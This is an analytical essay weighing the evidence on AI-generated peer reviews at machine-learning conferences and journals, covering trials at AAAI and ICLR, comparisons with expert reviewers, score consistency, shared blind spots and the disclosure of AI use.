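Authors and committee members rated both AI and human reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses, in which AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. These are the differences they report, with positive numbers favouring the AI reviews:

| Criterion | AI minus human |
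|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Respondents thought AI reviews were better at finding mistakes in papers but also more likely to make mistakes. Both can easily be true, since a reviewer who raises more points will make more correct points and more incorrect ones.

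Few people responded, and all were volunteers. Authors filled in only 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, which covers at most one paper in forty. The overall averages may also exaggerate the AI's lead, because authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rate reviews more harshly than committee members do, perhaps because a review has just led to their paper's rejection, this mix lowers the human average. The preference for AI reviews was indeed weaker among committee members.

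About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments about the trial was that the AI was bad at judging how new or important the work was.

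People may find AI-generated reviews useful without wanting them to be official. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

### AI comments on reviewers' drafts

ICLR's 2025 trial of private AI comments on reviews kept the LLM further from the decision, and the trial's designers told the LLM not to suggest new criticisms. Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 reviews to receive comments. Of these, 2,692 needed none and the comments on another 829 failed the system's own quality tests, so 18,946 reviews received comments. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, and cost about 50 cents per review.

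Reviewers revised 27% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. That comparison slightly overstates the system's effect because the 27% excludes reviews that were already good. If reviewers revised those as rarely as the control group did, the rate for all selected reviews would be about 24%, still more than 14 points above the control group.

Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had picked these examples from reviewers who followed most of the advice, so the figure does not describe the average revision. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer, which may have made them more appealing. The trial had no clear effect on acceptance. Of the papers with at least one selected review, 32.3% were accepted, compared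 with 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some venues have kept AI feedback out of acceptance decisions. ICML gave authors private AI comments on about 4,500 papers before its 2026 deadline, as ICLR later did. EMNLP 2026 shows authors an AI review only after the rebuttal period and asks them how accurate it was.

### AI reviews against well-paid experts

The strongest result in favour of AI reviews comes from outside machine learning conferences. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (22 October 2026), King and Worthington report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

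They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives university faculty feedback before they submit to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who must read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages. The service had collected 134 such reviews since 2019, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, so he has no obvious reason to want its reviewers to do worse in the comparison.

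Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with only the paper and the instructions that human reviewers get, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, an LLM from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews. It picked the better review overall and in each relevant area (such as methods, framing or sources), and scored each review from 0 to 10. It compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times.

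GPT-5.5 might be biased toward AI prose, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that in one check where GPT-5.5 had the full manuscript, it picked the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

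Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, also preferred the AI reviews in most cases. This is the most persuasive part of the study because it does not rely on an AI judge, but the editors compared only ten pairs of reviews. Even if they had preferred the AI review in all ten, the true preference rate could be as low as about 70%.

The rapidPeer reviewers also had a different job from ICLR's reviewers. They were instructed to help the author improve the paper and not to dwell on whether it met a particular journal's standard. An AI could be excellent at that and still be poor at choosing which papers to accept. King and Worthington also did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers.

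Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite two from 2026 with opposite results, though they name only the products, not the model versions. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors of a cardiology journal blindly rate reviews of 40 manuscripts, and the AI reviews scored higher on five of seven criteria. Carnegie Mellon University had scientists judge AI and human reviews, and reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

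| Comparison | AI | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 survey, 2025 | Multi-stage system on a 2025 LLM | Authors and committee, who knew which was AI | AI ahead on six of nine criteria |
| King and Worthington, October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 and three former editors, blind | AI ahead on every measure |
| *BMJ Open*, 2026 | ChatGPT | Comparison of the points raised | Humans more detailed and varied |
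| Cardiology journal, 2026 | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Two editors, blind | AI ahead on five of seven criteria |
| CMU | GPT-5.2 | Scientists | AI level with or above the best human on 48.6% of papers |

CMU's result is better for the AI than it looks, because an AI exactly as good as a paper's three human reviewers would come top only a quarter of the time, ignoring ties. Together, the comparisons suggest that recent models write feedback at least as good as an ordinary reviewer's. They are weaker evidence about the models that ICLR reviewers had in October 2025, before Opus 4.8 existed.

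### Whether an AI repeats its own score

One argument for AI reviewing is that it should be more consistent than human reviewing. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested the consistency of AI models by having them review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten reviews for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for only about a third.

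Voss treats this as a failure of the most basic requirement of reviewing. But ten identical scores in a row is a severe test. If a model gave its usual score 94% of the time, independently in each run, it would do so ten times running for

0.94^10 ≈ 54%

of the papers, close to GPT-6-Sol's result. A model that gave its usual score 89% of the time would manage it for about 31%. And for at least 91.5% of the papers, whatever the model, all ten scores lay within one point of each other. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared only two runs per paper, on 150 papers. The ratings differed for 5% to 6% of papers with the most consistent reviewers and 10% to 38% with the rest.

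There is no equivalent figure for humans, because nobody has asked the same person to review one paper ten times with no memory of the earlier attempts. Different people disagree far more. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) calculated from 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions that one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two.

A model can also give a paper the same score every time without judging it well. A program that gave every paper a 6 would be perfectly consistent, and some models come close to giving every paper the same score. Guo found that GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 ICLR 2027 papers a 2 on the conference's new four-point scale.

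AI ratings also vary between model versions. On the main sample of up to 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 rated 82% a 3 or 4, the positive half of the scale. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 12%, and human reviewers for 31%. The gap between the two models was still 52 percentage points on 183 randomly drawn submissions, and no paper moved up from the older model to the newer one. Running the same version again changed the verdict on only one paper in each case.

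The two versions did rank papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 across another 57 papers. A conference that wanted AI scores would therefore do better to use a model's ranking than a fixed threshold. When a reviewer copies an AI score without disclosing it, the harshness of that score could also depend on which version the reviewer subscribes to.

An AI's scores can help distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested AIPR, a reviewing tool he developed, on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. Its scores separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.82, about the same as Baumann and colleagues found for the average human score, even though AIPR had no influence on the decisions. However, the test was easier than real reviewing because a third of the accepted papers in the sample were orals, the conference's top tier.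 AIPR's scores also varied less between runs than scores from the same model given a one-paragraph prompt (a standard deviation of 0.7 points out of 100, against 2.8).

### The case for leaving the judgement to people

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews. Alex Imas, who helped to audit AI detectors, has raised two further concerns: that AI reviews may crowd out human ones, and that checking them is costly. Put together, the argument runs like this:

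1. AI reviews contain errors, and it takes someone who knows the field to find them.
2. That person could have spent the time writing a review, so AI saves little work unless nobody checks it.
3. If AI reviews are instant and nearly free, people will stop writing their own.
4. AI reviewers resemble each other, so several of them tell an area chair less than several people would.
5. Authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the science.

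If all this is true, conferences may use AI to help reviewers but should leave the verdict to people.

AI reviews contain false claims, and the number per review may grow even as models improve. Guo had critiques by two versions of Claude Opus rewritten in a neutral format. The older version listed a median of 12 weaknesses per paper and the newer one 27. An LLM checked these points against 30 of the papers and found that the text contradicted 8% of the older version's and 5% of the newer one's, or about 1.0 and 1.4 false claims per paper. An area chair would also have to look through more than twice as many points from the newer version to find the false ones.

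Human reviews need checking too. If King and Worthington are right that experts make incorrect claims three times as often as AI reviewers, trusting a person's review unchecked is the bigger risk. Checking a point is also usually quicker than finding it, since a reader who is told that a proof skips a case can go straight to the proof. Judgements of novelty and importance are harder to check because a reader can't verify them by looking at one part of the paper, and AAAI's participants complained about these judgements.

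### Whether AI reviews crowd out human ones

AAAI replaced no human reviewers, so its trial can't show what people would do if they came to rely on the AI. Some participants feared that reviewers would gradually lose their reviewing skills. At ICLR, whenever a reviewer pasted in a chatbot's answer, AI replaced a review that the conference had assigned to a person.

An official AI review could make it less attractive for reviewers to submit chatbot output, since that output adds nothing to a paper that already has an AI review and the area chair can see how similar the two are. But reviewers who can read the official review before writing their own may borrow from it. EMNLP avoids this by withholding its AI reviews until after the rebuttal.

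The ICLR 2025 trial offers the best evidence that AI can also increase human effort. The system flagged vague criticism in reviewers' own reviews and left them to fix it. Reviewers selected for AI comments later wrote replies to authors that were 5.5% longer on average, and the authors' rebuttals to them were 6% longer. These effects are small, and length is a crude measure of effort, but they came from a randomised trial and suggest that the AI comments did not reduce human effort.

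### Shared blind spots

Conferences ask several people to review a paper because each may notice something different. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of missing a serious flaw. Four reviewers working independently would all miss it about 2.6% of the time (0.4^4). If all four submitted the same chatbot's review, they would miss it 40% of the time.

Real AI reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 ICLR 2026 papers and used an embedding model to compare reviews of the same paper. The average similarity was 0.882 for the AI reviews and 0.811 for the human ones, a large difference of 1.47 standard deviations. If both sets of similarities follow a bell curve, the AI reviews of a randomly chosen paper would be more alike than the human reviews of another about 85% of the time. The AI reviewers' scores also had a correlation of 0.49 with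 each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores.

The AI reviews were also repetitive across papers. Similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.470 for people, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of the papers included a question beginning "how does the method handle". Using a single prompt for the agents probably exaggerated the effect, which was much smaller among real ICLR 2026 reviews.

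Because embeddings also reflect style, *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) instead used an LLM to list the problems each review raised and match those that were the same. For two reviews of the same ICLR 2026 paper, an average of 12.0% of the problems on the shorter list also appeared on the other. A year later, the average was 21.3%.

Among reviews of the same paper, two that an AI detector had flagged overlapped 4.5 points more than two it had not. Having an LLM reword human reviews raised the overlap by less than a point, so style explains only part of the difference. The number of new problems that a third review added fell modestly, from 6.1 in 2026 to 5.5 in 2027. Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, perhaps because reviewers had used LLMs in ways that leave no trace in the text.

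Yuxiang Wei and colleagues combined reviews from eight models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, on 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the reviews still did not mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026).

That sounds like a serious shared blind spot, but people miss each other's points too. If each human reviewer repeats 12% of a colleague's criticisms, as Gusev found for 2026, and does so independently, eight people would together miss

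0.88^8 ≈ 36%

of them. Gusev and Wei's team matched criticisms in different ways, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that eight AI models do not cover a person's concerns much worse than eight other people would.

Baumann and colleagues also found that changing only a paper's wording can raise the scores AI reviewers give it. Clear writing impresses people too, and the finding is a much stronger objection to AI scores than to AI reviews without scores, like AAAI's.

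### The noise in human reviewing

The strongest reply to the argument is that human judgement is a poor standard. In the NeurIPS 2021 consistency experiment, separate groups of reviewers assessed the same papers. About half of the papers that one group accepted would have received a different decision from the other. If each group had picked a quarter of the papers at random, the figure would have been three quarters. The reviewers did better than chance, but an author whose paper was near the acceptance threshold could reasonably feel that luck had decided the outcome.

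Baumann and colleagues answer that errors by many people with different expertise partly cancel out, while AI models trained on similar data tend to err in the same direction. That is right in principle, but a paper gets only about four reviews, too few for errors to cancel out much, as the NeurIPS result shows.

AI scores may already be less noisy than a single person's. Guo compared Claude Opus 5.5 with human reviewers on 99 ICLR 2027 papers, measuring each against the average rating of two other reviewers. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with that average, and a single human reviewer's had 0.23, though with so few papers the difference could just about be due to chance. In Wei's study, the panel of eight models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 people would. Each added model therefore helps less than an added person, but it costs far less.

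These comparisons use human ratings to measure paper quality, and nobody has an independent record of which papers were good. An AI that had learned the reviewers' prejudices would therefore score well.

Random errors by human reviewers do a little harm to many authors. A paper that draws two careless reviewers one year can go to another conference and draw better ones. But if every conference relied on the same few models, a paper of a kind that those models undervalue would get the same verdict everywhere, which could shut out a whole line of research. This is a good reason to keep people involved in the decision even if an AI is more accurate on the average paper.

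### What secrecy adds

Knowing that an AI wrote a review makes it hard to rate fairly. Kim and colleagues document that ICML's form for area chairs lists a review that "appears to be fully LLM-generated" as an example of one that deserves an "extremely low" rating. An area chair following the form would have given such a review the worst mark however accurate it was. King and Worthington's editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, mostly preferred the AI-written ones. Area chairs in the NeurIPS 2026 experiment will also rate reviews without knowing which reviewers had help from an LLM.

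Hiding that a review is AI-written does harm even when the review is good, because an area chair may mistake two reviews from the same chatbot for independent agreement. A label would let the area chair give that agreement less weight and seek a human opinion on the paper's novelty before relying on the AI's.

Labeling a review as AI-written would not make up for the loss of a human reviewer. AAAI paid less than a dollar for each AI review and kept its human reviews. When an ICLR reviewer secretly submitted a chatbot's review, the paper lost one of its roughly four human reviewers, and the conference received a review it could have bought for about what AAAI paid.
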